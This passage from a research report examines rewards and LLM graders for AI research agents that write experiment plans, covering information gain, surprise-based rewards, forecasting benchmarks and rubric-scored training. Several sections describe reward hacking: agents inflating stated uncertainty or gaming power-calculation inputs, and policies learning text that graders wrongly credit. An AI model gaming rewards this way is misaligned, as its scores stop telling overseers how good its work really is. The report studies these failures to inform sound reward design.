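H is entropy. For the sycophancy experiment, suppose there is either a 3-point reduction or no effect. The table compares four experiments, counting only whether the agent finds a significant reduction.

| Experiment | Prior probability that the penalty works | Uncertainty about the result | Expected information gain |
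|---|---|---|---|
| 12 runs per arm | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.75 bits |
| 12 runs per arm | 99% | 0.36 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 3 runs per arm | 50% | 0.63 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 1 run per arm, seed standard deviation of 20 points | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.001 bits |

The last experiment has only one run per arm and therefore no significance test, so the agent reports only which model has the lower endorsement rate. The result is as hard to predict as a coin toss, but it is almost all noise, so the agent learns almost nothing about the penalty. A reward for unpredictable results would score this experiment as highly as the first one. A reward for information gain would give it almost no credit, because the result would be nearly as likely if the penalty did nothing.

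A program can calculate expected information gain before the run, so it could be part of a results-blind reward for the plan. The calculation needs the prior probability of the hypothesis and the probability of each result if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. These result probabilities come from the same calculation as statistical power, and an agent could game them in the same way. If the agent compared no effect with an implausible 15-point reduction, the calculated gain from three runs per arm would rise from 0.11 to about 0.9 bits. The effect size should therefore come from the task here too.

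The prior must come from a source independent of the agent, such as a reference forecaster that receives no reward from the answer. A reward for uncertainty is highest at 50%, so the agent would learn to write 50% for every hypothesis, and no result could show that it had believed something else. Adding a penalty for inaccuracy only partly solves this. If the reward is q(1 − q) minus the Brier loss, where q is the stated probability, an agent that believes a hypothesis is 99% likely to be true does best to state about 75%.

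Like PCI's criteria, information gain doesn't account for importance, so an open question about a trivial detail can score as high as one about whether a safety method works.

### Rewarding a model's surprise

The closest existing system, *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), measures how much a result changes a language model's estimate that a hypothesis is true. Its agent proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them with code. The system asks a language model several times whether each hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result, and turns the answers into a probability distribution. If the distribution's average crosses 50%, the hypothesis counts as a surprise, and the search then explores similar hypotheses. For example, if the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the result and once out of 10 afterward, the average falls from 75%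 to about 45%.

On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, this search found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. Domain experts were also surprised by about two-thirds of the findings that surprised the model. The system uses surprise to guide a search and doesn't train the model on it. Surprise would have the problems of self-reported uncertainty if it were used as a training reward, because a model could increase its reward by understating its confidence in things it knew. It would also reward surprising results caused by bugs.

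In a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) identify another fault. The original system never updates the model's starting beliefs, so it can count the same discovery again in a slightly different form. They showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its starting belief. In searches of 200 hypotheses, this reduced the average number of surprises by about 37%, from 85.1 to 53.3. This is a net figure, because the earlier findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. Human experts reviewed some of the original surprises and judged earlier findings informative for 30% of those in neuroscience and 25% of those in social science.

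Using the updated beliefs in the reward hardly changed how many new surprises the search found. The number of surprises under the updated beliefs rose by about 31% when the researchers also filtered out hypotheses that earlier findings already bore on and favored ones unlike those already tested.

### How well models forecast machine learning experiments

A reference forecaster is useful only if it can predict results reasonably well. In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, using 288 ideas for improving or worsening solutions to eight past competition tasks. Three language models each proposed 12 ideas per task and wrote the code for them. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and score, the idea and the code change. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left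 269 ideas.

The table gives R², the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, and how often each model predicted the right direction. Bansal and colleagues also fitted a line of predicted changes against actual changes. The last column is R² divided by the slope of that line, calculated from their figures.

| Model | R² | Correct direction | Slope | Average actual change per unit predicted |
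|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Even an ideal forecaster would have a slope below 1 on this plot, because it cannot foresee the part of a large change that is due to chance. The fact that every slope is below 1 therefore doesn't establish Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that all the models underestimate large changes. The last column is more useful to a developer because it shows how much the score changes when a model predicts a change of a given size. By this measure, the predictions are too large, and the developer should shrink them by 20–40%.

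Accuracy varied widely by task. The R² for Opus 5.5 ranged from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, and for GPT-6 Astra it was as low as 0.02 on classifying leaves. The models' predictions were no more optimistic for their own ideas than for those of other models, which would matter if the same model served as agent and reference. Each idea had only one run, so it is unclear how accurate a perfect forecaster could have been. All the tasks were small, with a 15-minute limit per run.

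In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments on AI research tasks and how well they forecast the results. For the forecasting part, they took 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four tasks and asked each model to predict an experiment's score from the earlier experiments and scores in the same run. They divided each prediction error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that run and capped the result at 2. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561. To estimate how much error was unavoidable, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds and found that even a forecaster that knew the true average would have an error of 0.211.

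According to Jaffe and Sherburn, models have closed half the gap between the last-score baseline and this limit, bringing their error to about 0.41. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. The true limit is probably higher than 0.211, because the estimate leaves out differences in how a coding agent implements the same description. In other runs, Jaffe and Sherburn made a model keep thinking between experiments, and it often began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. It used experimental compute about 1.4 times as efficiently as it did without the extra thinking, but the confidence interval includes the possibility of no improvement.

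Records of past experiments can improve a language model's predictions more than switching to a better model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, which had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 processors. They define a research world model as a language model that predicts what a proposed change would do in a given setting. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the experiments in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the results. Across five settings, giving the model records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. In a separate test on five pretraining settings, records from other settings raised it from 0.628 to 0.729.

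Among 13 language models compared in one pretraining setting, the weakest with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). But a better ranking does not guarantee a better estimate of effect size. Records from other settings reduced the average error by only about 7%, and increased it in one of the five settings.

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 497,000 past runs to predict what a machine learning program would print, including errors and scores. On 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models they prompted. It predicted the score to within 5% for 78.1% of the programs that had one. Copying the score of the most similar past program achieved 55.6%, so some of the accuracy comes from familiarity with the tasks.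 The model also produces a confidence level, and the agent runs most programs for real only when confidence is low. Confidence here is the probability of the most likely outcome, either a particular type of error or a run without errors, so it doesn't show how uncertain a successful program's result is.

### Forecasts as a reference for surprise

A developer could get a forecast from a separate model before each run and use it as the reference for scoring the agent's prediction or as the prior for calculating information gain. The forecasting studies mostly collected single numbers, so the developer would first have to turn the forecast into probabilities, for example by using the model's past errors. Suppose the model predicts a 2-point reduction in sycophancy, and its errors on similar experiments have a standard deviation of 2 points. The probabilities of the four readings are then about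 56% for a reduction, 33% for an effect too small to matter, 7% for an inconclusive result and 3% for an increase. Nobody appears to have tested whether probabilities obtained this way are reliable for new kinds of experiments.

The reference may also get worse during training. Lin and colleagues rewarded a policy for proposing experiments that a forecaster expected to succeed, which is an outcome reward based on predicted rather than measured results. They tested how accurately the forecaster ranked pairs of proposals by comparing its rankings with real results. With a fixed set of 100 past experiments to draw on, its accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% after 128 steps, which is worse than chance. In one setting, it kept predicting gains from an optimizer change that made the model worse, and the policy proposed more and more experiments of that kind. When the researchers periodically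 ran the highest-rated proposals and gave the forecaster the results, its accuracy stayed at 61% or higher. A reference for surprise would probably need similar updates, because the agent would also be rewarded for finding its errors.

Even with a reliable reference, the developer should be careful about rewarding surprising results. Suppose that in 2% of sycophancy experiments, a bug reverses the sign of the penalty and therefore its effect. With the probabilities above, about a quarter of apparent increases in sycophancy would come from the bug, compared with about 0.1% of apparent reductions. It would be safer to use the forecast to decide which results to check. If a result had a forecast probability of only 3%, the developer could have a second agent rewrite the code and repeat the experiment with new seeds before accepting the result.

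## How well graders judge a plan before it is run

A grader can score a plan without predicting the result, but it has to recognize flaws that a program can't detect, such as a missing control. In recent tests, language models have often missed such flaws, or identified them but still approved the plan.

### Which proposals models approve

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real research. The researchers began with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a major machine learning conference whose reviewers rate a paper's soundness separately from its overall quality. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed. They counted papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more as sound and those with 2 or less as unsound, and dropped the rest. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results, and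 other models checked the extracts against the paper. This left 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

Twelve models classified each proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt called for a step-by-step justification and a verdict. The strict prompt added an instruction to reject a proposal unless it showed clear evidence of rigor. The table gives the share of proposals the models approved.

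| Model | Unsound, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Unsound, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The strict prompt made models reject more proposals of both kinds. It improved Opus 4.6's judgments overall, but GPT-5.4, the most accurate model under the standard prompt, rejected every proposal. Developers can't assume a prompt that works for one grader will work for another.

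Ho and colleagues tested several explanations for the false approvals. Familiarity with the papers doesn't seem to be the cause, because models approved about as many unsound proposals from 2026, after their training data ended, as from earlier. Larger models were not consistently better, and in one family the false approval rate rose from 69% to 81% as the models grew from 2 billion to 35 billion parameters. A system that searched the literature before scoring each proposal from 0 to 10 still approved about two-thirds of the unsound ones with a pass mark of 8, and almost all with a pass mark of 7.

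A program that judged proposals only by length approved 63.3% of the sound ones and 41.5% of the unsound ones. This 22-point difference is slightly larger than the average model's 18 points under the standard prompt, but the program had a small advantage because the researchers set its length cutoff using the same proposals.

The content of a plan does affect a model's verdict. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But this flaw is far more obvious than an untuned baseline, and they didn't repeat the test with other models or other types of flaw.

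Sometimes a model finds a plan's flaw but gives it too little weight. One unsound proposal described a speech model that learns from both audio and video but needs only one of them when in use, and claimed that this would save computation. GPT-5.4 wrote that the plan included no measure of computation, but still approved it, citing the plan's familiar datasets and good baselines. If a rubric had included a separate item for whether the plan measures everything it claims, the same observation would have lowered the plan's score.

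### Limits of the labels

The ICLR reviewers had read complete papers, so disappointing results may have lowered their soundness scores. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and experimental plan alone. Under the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these experts considered unsound. The rate was 65.3% when the reviewers' labels were used to decide which of the same 327 proposals were unsound.

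However, the experts and the reviewers often disagreed about individual proposals. Based on the published percentages, they agreed on 260 of the 327 (a kappa of about 0.53), and the experts rejected 50 of the 119 proposals the reviewers had rated as sound. Details or results in the full papers may have reassured the reviewers, or the experts may have had higher standards. Only one expert judged each proposal, so it is unclear how often two experts would agree, or how accurate a grader could be.

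The prompt also mixed rigor with importance, and PCI's criteria exclude importance. It defined a low rating as a "weak scientific contribution" and a high one as a strong contribution, so a model could have approved a badly designed experiment because the question seemed valuable. Dropping the middle scores removed the most ambiguous proposals, which a grader would have to score in training.

### What the error rates imply

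The share of approved plans that are unsound depends on how often the policy writes unsound plans. A grader with the standard prompt approves 74.0% of unsound plans and 91.8% of sound ones. If half of all plans are unsound, about 45% of approved plans are unsound (0.740 / (0.740 + 0.918)).

| Unsound plans before grading | Unsound among approved, standard prompt | Unsound among approved, strict prompt |
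|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 12% |
| 50% | 45% | 35% |
| 80% | 76% | 69% |

When half of the plans are sound, the strict prompt approves only 28% of all plans, and more than a third of those are unsound. The last row may be closer to the start of training, when a policy might write mostly poor plans and approval would be very weak evidence that a plan is sound.

GRPO learns from score differences between plans in the same group, so the number of approvals matters less than whether the better plan gets the higher score. Suppose a group contains one sound and one unsound plan, and the grader's errors on them are independent. At the average rates for the standard prompt, the grader approves only the sound plan 24% of the time and only the unsound plan 6% of the time. The other 70% of the time, both plans get the same score and the policy learns nothing. With the strict prompt, the figures are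 29% and 13%. The policy gets feedback more often, but about 30% of that feedback favors the wrong plan, compared with 20% under the standard prompt.

### Ideas before and after execution

Human experts also struggle to judge research from a description. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Each researcher received a random idea from one of their preferred topics and spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers then scored the papers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written the ideas. The table compares these scores with those that other reviewers had given the ideas before anyone carried them out.

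| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Effectiveness scores fell after execution by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ideas, and the difference between these declines was statistically significant. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before execution and lower afterward, but the later difference was not significant when Si and colleagues treated each idea as one observation. For most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly correlated with its score afterward.

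These results mainly concern how promising an idea is. Before execution, the effectiveness score was a guess about whether the method would work, and a results-blind reward deliberately excludes such guesses. The reviewers rated soundness only after execution (human ideas averaged 5.38 and AI ideas 4.73), so the study can't show how well anyone judged a design's soundness in advance.

The written reviews provide some evidence about rigor. Reviewers who read only the idea rarely discussed experimental details and almost never mentioned missing baselines or ablations, while reviewers of the finished papers raised both. The idea-only reviewers may have overlooked these problems because nothing prompted them to look, which is a reason to give graders a rubric that covers each one.

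The study also shows how a plan can get credit for work that is never done. Several AI ideas called for experts or native speakers to rate a model's answers. A reviewer praised one such plan, saying native speakers would make the analysis a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped the planned human ratings from six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving out these six did not change the main finding, but a plan-stage reward would have credited all six for the human ratings unless a budget gate had caught them.

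### Predicting whether a run will succeed

Developers can train a grader on records of past experiments to recognize impractical plans. In *HARPA*, Vasu, Jansen and colleagues (2025) generated 1,222 proposals and had CodeScientist, an AI agent that writes and runs experiments in Python, attempt each one five times. They kept the run that best matched each proposal. About 29% of the proposals succeeded, 52% failed and 19% were uncertain.

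Vasu and colleagues then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to compare two proposals and predict which would succeed. A larger model with access to the execution logs first compared proposals and wrote explanations that referred only to the proposals. The smaller model learned to imitate these explanations, then received rewards for correct predictions. On 186 new pairs, each with one success and one failure, it chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 52% for the same model without this training.

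Whether this brings the result back into the reward depends on the definition of success. In HARPA, a run succeeds if the agent carried out the experiment faithfully, even if the hypothesis turned out to be wrong. One run counted as a success even though it found that a new way of searching documents was slower than the standard method and no more accurate. Predicting this kind of success is close to judging feasibility, which is part of PCI's criterion 1C. A grader trained to predict which methods would beat their baselines, as Si and colleagues suggest for future work, would instead reward plans for their predicted results.

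But the grader's reasoning can introduce a preference for favorable results. HARPA's rubric has an item called "expected hypothesis validity", which should give equal credit for clear support and clear rejection. In a published example, the larger model scored one proposal lower on this item partly because its method "may not necessarily improve performance", and scored the other higher partly because an improvement seemed logical. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the smaller model was trained on thousands of such explanations. A developer could reword the item to score whether the experiment would give a clear answer in either direction.

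The automatic check of whether each run was faithful could also bias the success labels, because it might misclassify a method that doesn't work as a faulty implementation. Experts could check a sample of the labels with the results hidden.

A grader trained this way could also learn to favor simple experiments. Adding an ablation or a reversed sycophancy penalty requires more code, which creates more chances of failure, so a more rigorous plan could score lower. A developer could use predicted success only to reject plans that are very unlikely to run, so that the simplest plans get no extra credit. The grader would also need new records whenever the research agent changed, since a more capable agent could carry out experiments that CodeScientist could not.

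### Computing as much as possible

When the grader is unreliable, computed items can account for most of the score difference between a precise plan and a vague one. In the earlier rubric for the sycophancy experiment, the precise plan scored 0.875 and the vague plan 0.125. Suppose the grader credits 91.8% of the judged items that a plan meets and 74.0% of those it doesn't, which are the average rates under the standard prompt. The expected scores become about 0.92 and 0.58, so the difference falls from 0.75 to 0.34. Computed items contribute 0.25 of that 0.34, although they have only a quarter of the total weight. The grader would also credit the precise plan's missing control about three times out of four, so adding the control would raise the plan's expected score only slightly.

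These error rates are for whole plans, and a grader may do better on specific items. Developers should still compute whatever they can, including the number of tuning runs for each condition.

### Comparing plans instead of scoring them

For the items that need judgment, graders are more accurate when they see two plans together. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiments from highly rated machine learning papers and used a language model to add one flaw to each, such as tuning one method more than another or letting test data into training. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. A grader saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the better plan both times, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. Claude Opus 5 did this for 77.9% of the pairs and Opus 4.6 for 43%, so newer graders may also make fewer errors than those Ho and colleagues tested.

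Scoring plans separately was less reliable than comparing them directly. Ebadian and colleagues had models separately score the two plans in each of 1,000 pairs. Opus 5 gave the original plan a higher score in 68.8% of pairs. When it compared the plans directly, it chose the original at least 86% of the time, counting each order of presentation separately. Guessing would give 50% on either test. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse with separate scores. Fixed rubrics written for each experiment did not close the gap, which counts against relying on judged rubric items alone, even specific ones.

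The benchmark excludes pairs that some models found easy, which makes the graders look worse than they would on a typical set of flaws. The researchers also estimate from a human review that about 14% of the remaining pairs don't contain a clear flaw, so even an ideal grader might not reach 100%.

Pairwise comparisons suit GRPO because all the plans in a group are for the same task. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of proposals, as *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) points out. Eight plans form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 grader calls. Scoring each plan once takes eight, but a single score may be too noisy. In a study of advice rather than research plans, *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), separate scores needed about seven calls per answer to reach a reliability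 of 0.8, while comparisons with a human-written reference needed 1.6.

A developer could likewise compare each plan with one reference plan written by an expert. Judging each pair in both orders would take 16 calls for eight plans. The reference would have to be about as good as the policy's own plans, because plans that all lost to it would all receive the same reward.

The order of the plans can also affect the verdict. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), which tests judgments of research ideas, ten models gave consistent verdicts on overall quality in 70.6% to 92.5% of comparisons when the order was swapped, but GPT-4o did so in only 45.0%. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of falsifiable research proposals, presents every pair in both orders. For training, a developer could count a win only if the grader chooses the same plan both times, and otherwise record a tie.

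Comparing plans doesn't show whether the better one is good enough. The best of eight bad plans would still earn a positive advantage, so developers would need to keep fixed minimums for statistical power and pass/fail checks on the budget.

### Calibrating the grader against experts

Before training, a developer can have experts mark a sample of plans item by item and measure how often the grader wrongly credits or rejects each item. At least two experts should mark each plan, to show how often experts disagree with each other. The sample also has to be fairly large. If the grader wrongly credits an item in 20% of the plans that fail it, testing it on 100 such plans gives that rate a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either way. The developer can then remove items on which the grader does little better than chance, and choose pass marks from the data instead of trying to make the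 prompt sound stricter.

Developers can test a grader with fewer expert labels by planting flaws in plans. For example, a developer could take a plan that experts have approved, give the baseline less tuning, and check whether the grader's score for fair comparison falls. Some edits should make the flawed version sound more detailed, because Ebadian and colleagues found that models sometimes mistook specificity for rigor. In one case, a model preferred a plan with a data leak because the plan disclosed the leak. This matters for a fixed plan form, which encourages agents to be specific about everything, including bad choices.

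On a set of difficult pairs, telling models which type of flaw to look for improved their accuracy more than telling them only that a flaw was present. The developer could therefore write each rubric item to check for one type of flaw, such as a difference between the conditions other than the penalty. But the models in that test had been told that one of the plans was flawed. With ordinary plans, the same items could lead a model to report flaws that don't exist, so the developer should also test the items on plans that experts consider sound.

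Experts also need to keep marking new plans during training, because the grader may make more mistakes as the policy learns what it rewards.

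## Training on plan scores, and how models learn to game them

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a team at Meta trained a language model to write research plans, using rubric scores as the only reward and running none of the experiments. Machine learning experts usually preferred the plans it wrote after training to those it wrote before, but found them less feasible and slightly less clear. After about 120 training steps, a stronger grader's scores stopped rising, even though the reward kept going up.

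### Rewarding plans without running them

The researchers built their training tasks from papers accepted at two major machine learning conferences. For each paper, a language model described up to three new insights and turned each one into a research goal, a draft rubric of 15 items and a reference plan. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, cut each rubric to ten items and kept the best goal from each paper, which left 6,872 training goals in machine learning. The researchers also built similar sets from medical papers and preprints in eight subjects.

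One goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Half of its rubric repeats requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The other half covers features that the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising the documentation.

The policy, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, received only the goal. It could reason at length before answering, but its final plan could not exceed 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan. It had the rubric and the reference plan, which made its task easier than the policy's.

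For each rubric item, the grader looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed any of seven general guidelines that it violated. To satisfy them, that part of the plan had to:

- meet the whole item
- be specific about how to do the work
- contain no overlooked flaws
- have a well-justified rationale
- avoid unnecessary cost and effort
- raise no ethical problems
- agree with the rest of the plan

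An item counted as met only if the grader listed no violations. The reward was the fraction of the ten items met, minus 1 if the plan was too long or lacked the required markers. A plan that met seven items but was too long, at 760 words, therefore scored −0.3, less than a short plan that met none. GRPO then compared eight plans for each goal.

The researchers found that models small enough to run on their own hardware were often too lenient as graders. Telling the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring the items made it stricter and brought its scores closer to those of larger models.

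### What experts thought of the plans

The researchers recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare plans for 100 goals from before and after training. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes for each judgment.

| Criterion | Experts preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
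| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The soundness result is the most relevant to results-blind review because experts considered whether a plan included checks for confounders and tests of rival hypotheses. The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

The trained model did worse on feasibility (part of PCI's criterion 1C) and clarity (part of 1D). Its plans were often more rigorous than the original model's but had more unnecessary steps. The researchers suggest that human scientists can remove those steps. A research agent that carries out its own plans would either use computing power on them or drop them without review.

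The experts agreed more on the average improvement than on individual plans. All three gave the same verdict for only 33 goals, favoring the trained model 31 times and the original twice. If each expert had picked the trained model's plan at random 70% of the time, all three would have agreed on about 37 goals. Tied scores may explain part of this shortfall. But GRPO learns from differences between individual plans, and this study provides little evidence that even experts can judge those differences consistently.

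Three frontier models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet) compared the same pairs. Their majority vote matched the experts' majority 69.2% of the time, but a program that always chose the trained model's plan would probably have done about as well. The vote's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.297. GPT-5 by itself had a kappa of 0.441, and Claude 4 Sonnet's was 0.076, hardly better than chance.

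Experts judged only the machine learning plans. The three models graded the medicine and preprint plans and gave the trained policies higher rubric scores. When the models compared plans directly, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still favored those from the trained policies, but Claude 4 Sonnet chose them less than 30% of the time.

The policy trained on medical goals also met about 15% more rubric items on machine learning goals than the original model. The researchers conclude that it had learned what makes a good plan in general. It could also have learned a writing style that graders like in every field, and rubric scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

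### Which parts of the reward mattered

The researchers tested which parts of their method were necessary by training a smaller policy (4 billion parameters) without each part in turn. Claude 4 Sonnet scored the resulting plans.

| Training | Rubric items met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Full method | 29.7% |
| Full method without the goal-specific items | 20.9% |
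| Full method without the general guidelines | 19.8% |
| Full method with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 23.3% |
| Full method without choosing the best goal from each paper | 28.8% |

The goal-specific items and the general guidelines each contributed about 9 or 10 points. The final scoring used both, which favors the full method, so the researchers also had models compare the plans directly. The models chose the full method's plans 63% of the time over plans from training on the guidelines alone, and 69% of the time over plans from training on the specific items alone. However, they rated the full method's plans more feasible in only 16% and 29% of these comparisons.

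Imitation failed partly because the policy copied the style of the reference plans and began to ignore the requirements of the goal. The reference plans were also poor examples. They came from the same papers as the rubrics but met only 24.1% of the rubric items, because the language model that summarized the papers had left out important details.

### Comparison with Stage 1 criteria

The researchers publish the tool-documentation rubric as an example. None of its ten items concerns seeds, statistical power or controls. Nine describe features the proposed method should have. The tenth comes closest to an experimental test, since it requires the method to work with several language models.

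Such items are probably rare in the full dataset, because the rubrics start from what was new in each paper, and repeating runs with different seeds is seldom new. One rubric isn't enough to tell how common they are, but the dataset is public, so a developer could count them.

The general guidelines overlap more with PCI's criteria:

| PCI criterion | Nearest guideline | What a Stage 1 reviewer would also check |
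|---|---|---|
| 1A: valid question | No ethical problems | Whether an experiment could answer the question |
| 1B: coherent hypotheses | Well-justified rationale | Whether the hypotheses are precise enough to test |
| 1C: sound and feasible methods | No overlooked flaws; no unnecessary cost | Statistical power, fair comparisons and controls |
| 1D: enough detail | Specific about how to do the work | Whether the authors could still choose their analysis after seeing the data |
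| 1E: outcome-neutral checks | None | Whether the experiment could detect an effect |

The guideline on overlooked flaws could catch a missing control, but the grader applied it only to the part of a plan that addressed a rubric item. If no item covered controls, a plan could leave them out without losing any reward.

### When the reward stops tracking quality

During training, the researchers compared the frozen grader's scores with Claude 4 Sonnet's. Both rose at first, but after about step 120 only the frozen grader's scores continued to rise. Later plans contained more superfluous details, which may have led the weaker grader to rate them as more specific. The researchers used the model from step 100 for their main results.

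For one guideline, the two graders' scores moved in opposite directions during training. The frozen grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated them as requiring more and more unnecessary cost and effort. The experts' low feasibility ratings for the step 100 model's plans support Claude 4 Sonnet's scores. Stopping training before the overall scores diverged therefore didn't prevent this problem.

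Claude 4 Sonnet is a weak standard because its preferences matched the experts' poorly. The divergence is good evidence that the policy was learning something specific to its own grader, but weaker evidence that the plans became worse overall, because no experts compared the early and late plans.

### Measuring rubric gaming

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions and measured this kind of divergence item by item. Neither this study nor the others discussed below on gaming and its defenses involved experiment plans, so the effects may be larger or smaller for a research agent.

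They trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect training. Every 25 steps, the researchers found the items that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

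Exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If the training grader newly credits 100 items of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%. Items that only one or two panel models reject do not count, so the measure is conservative.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel found that most of what the policy had newly learned to get credit for was missing from its answers. With the stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

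The starting rates partly reflect ordinary grading noise. A grader that wrongly credits an item at one check but not at the previous one adds to the rate even if the policy hasn't changed. The increase is therefore better evidence of gaming than the starting rate. In medicine, the researchers found that the rate rose by about 25 points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger policy did not prevent the problem.

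Results on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, support the panel's judgment. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader reached 31.6% by step 450.

The researchers also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the same family as the grader in the co-scientist study. It wrongly credited items in 37% of all its medical judgments and 31% of its science judgments, compared with 10% and 20% for GPT-4o-mini. The co-scientist grader had a reference plan and was told to look for weaknesses first, so it may have made fewer errors.

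### Three types of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited items into three types, each with two subtypes:

- The response met only part of an item with several requirements (36%).
- The grader credited something that the response implied but did not state, or stated without the required support (35%).
- The response covered a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific point (29%).

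The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the proportion of each kind of error was similar for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. A better grader therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

The table below applies the six subtypes to the sycophancy experiment. The shares come from the study, but the plans are invented examples.

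| Error | Share | Rubric item | Text that could wrongly earn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two requirements | 33% | Both conditions get equal tuning, on questions that are not in the final test | "Each condition gets three tuning runs" |
| Too few items in a list | 3% | The plan interprets each of the four possible results | Interpretations of a reduction and an increase only |
| Inferred content | 18% | The plan names a result that would count against the hypothesis | "The experiment will show whether the penalty works" |
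| Missing support | 17% | The plan justifies the number of runs | "A power analysis gave 12 runs per condition", with no inputs |
| Related idea | 8% | The plan measures how often the model contradicts users who are right | A test of general knowledge in which users make no claims |
| General topic | 21% | A positive control would expose an insensitive test | "As a positive control, we run the ordinary model on the test questions" |

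The positive control in the last row could not detect anything, because it includes no case in which the endorsement rate should rise.

Developers can prevent some of these errors by changing how the items are worded. They can split the tuning item into one for equal tuning and one for separate questions. They can also require numbers that a program can check, as in the power calculation, though an agent can still game the calculation's inputs. The last two rows are harder to grade because the grader has to understand what a test would measure.

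### Why rubrics favor long answers

A policy can also game a rubric that the grader applies correctly. Most rubric items reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a control. An extra sentence might satisfy another item and will rarely lower the score, so the policy tends to score higher by adding material.

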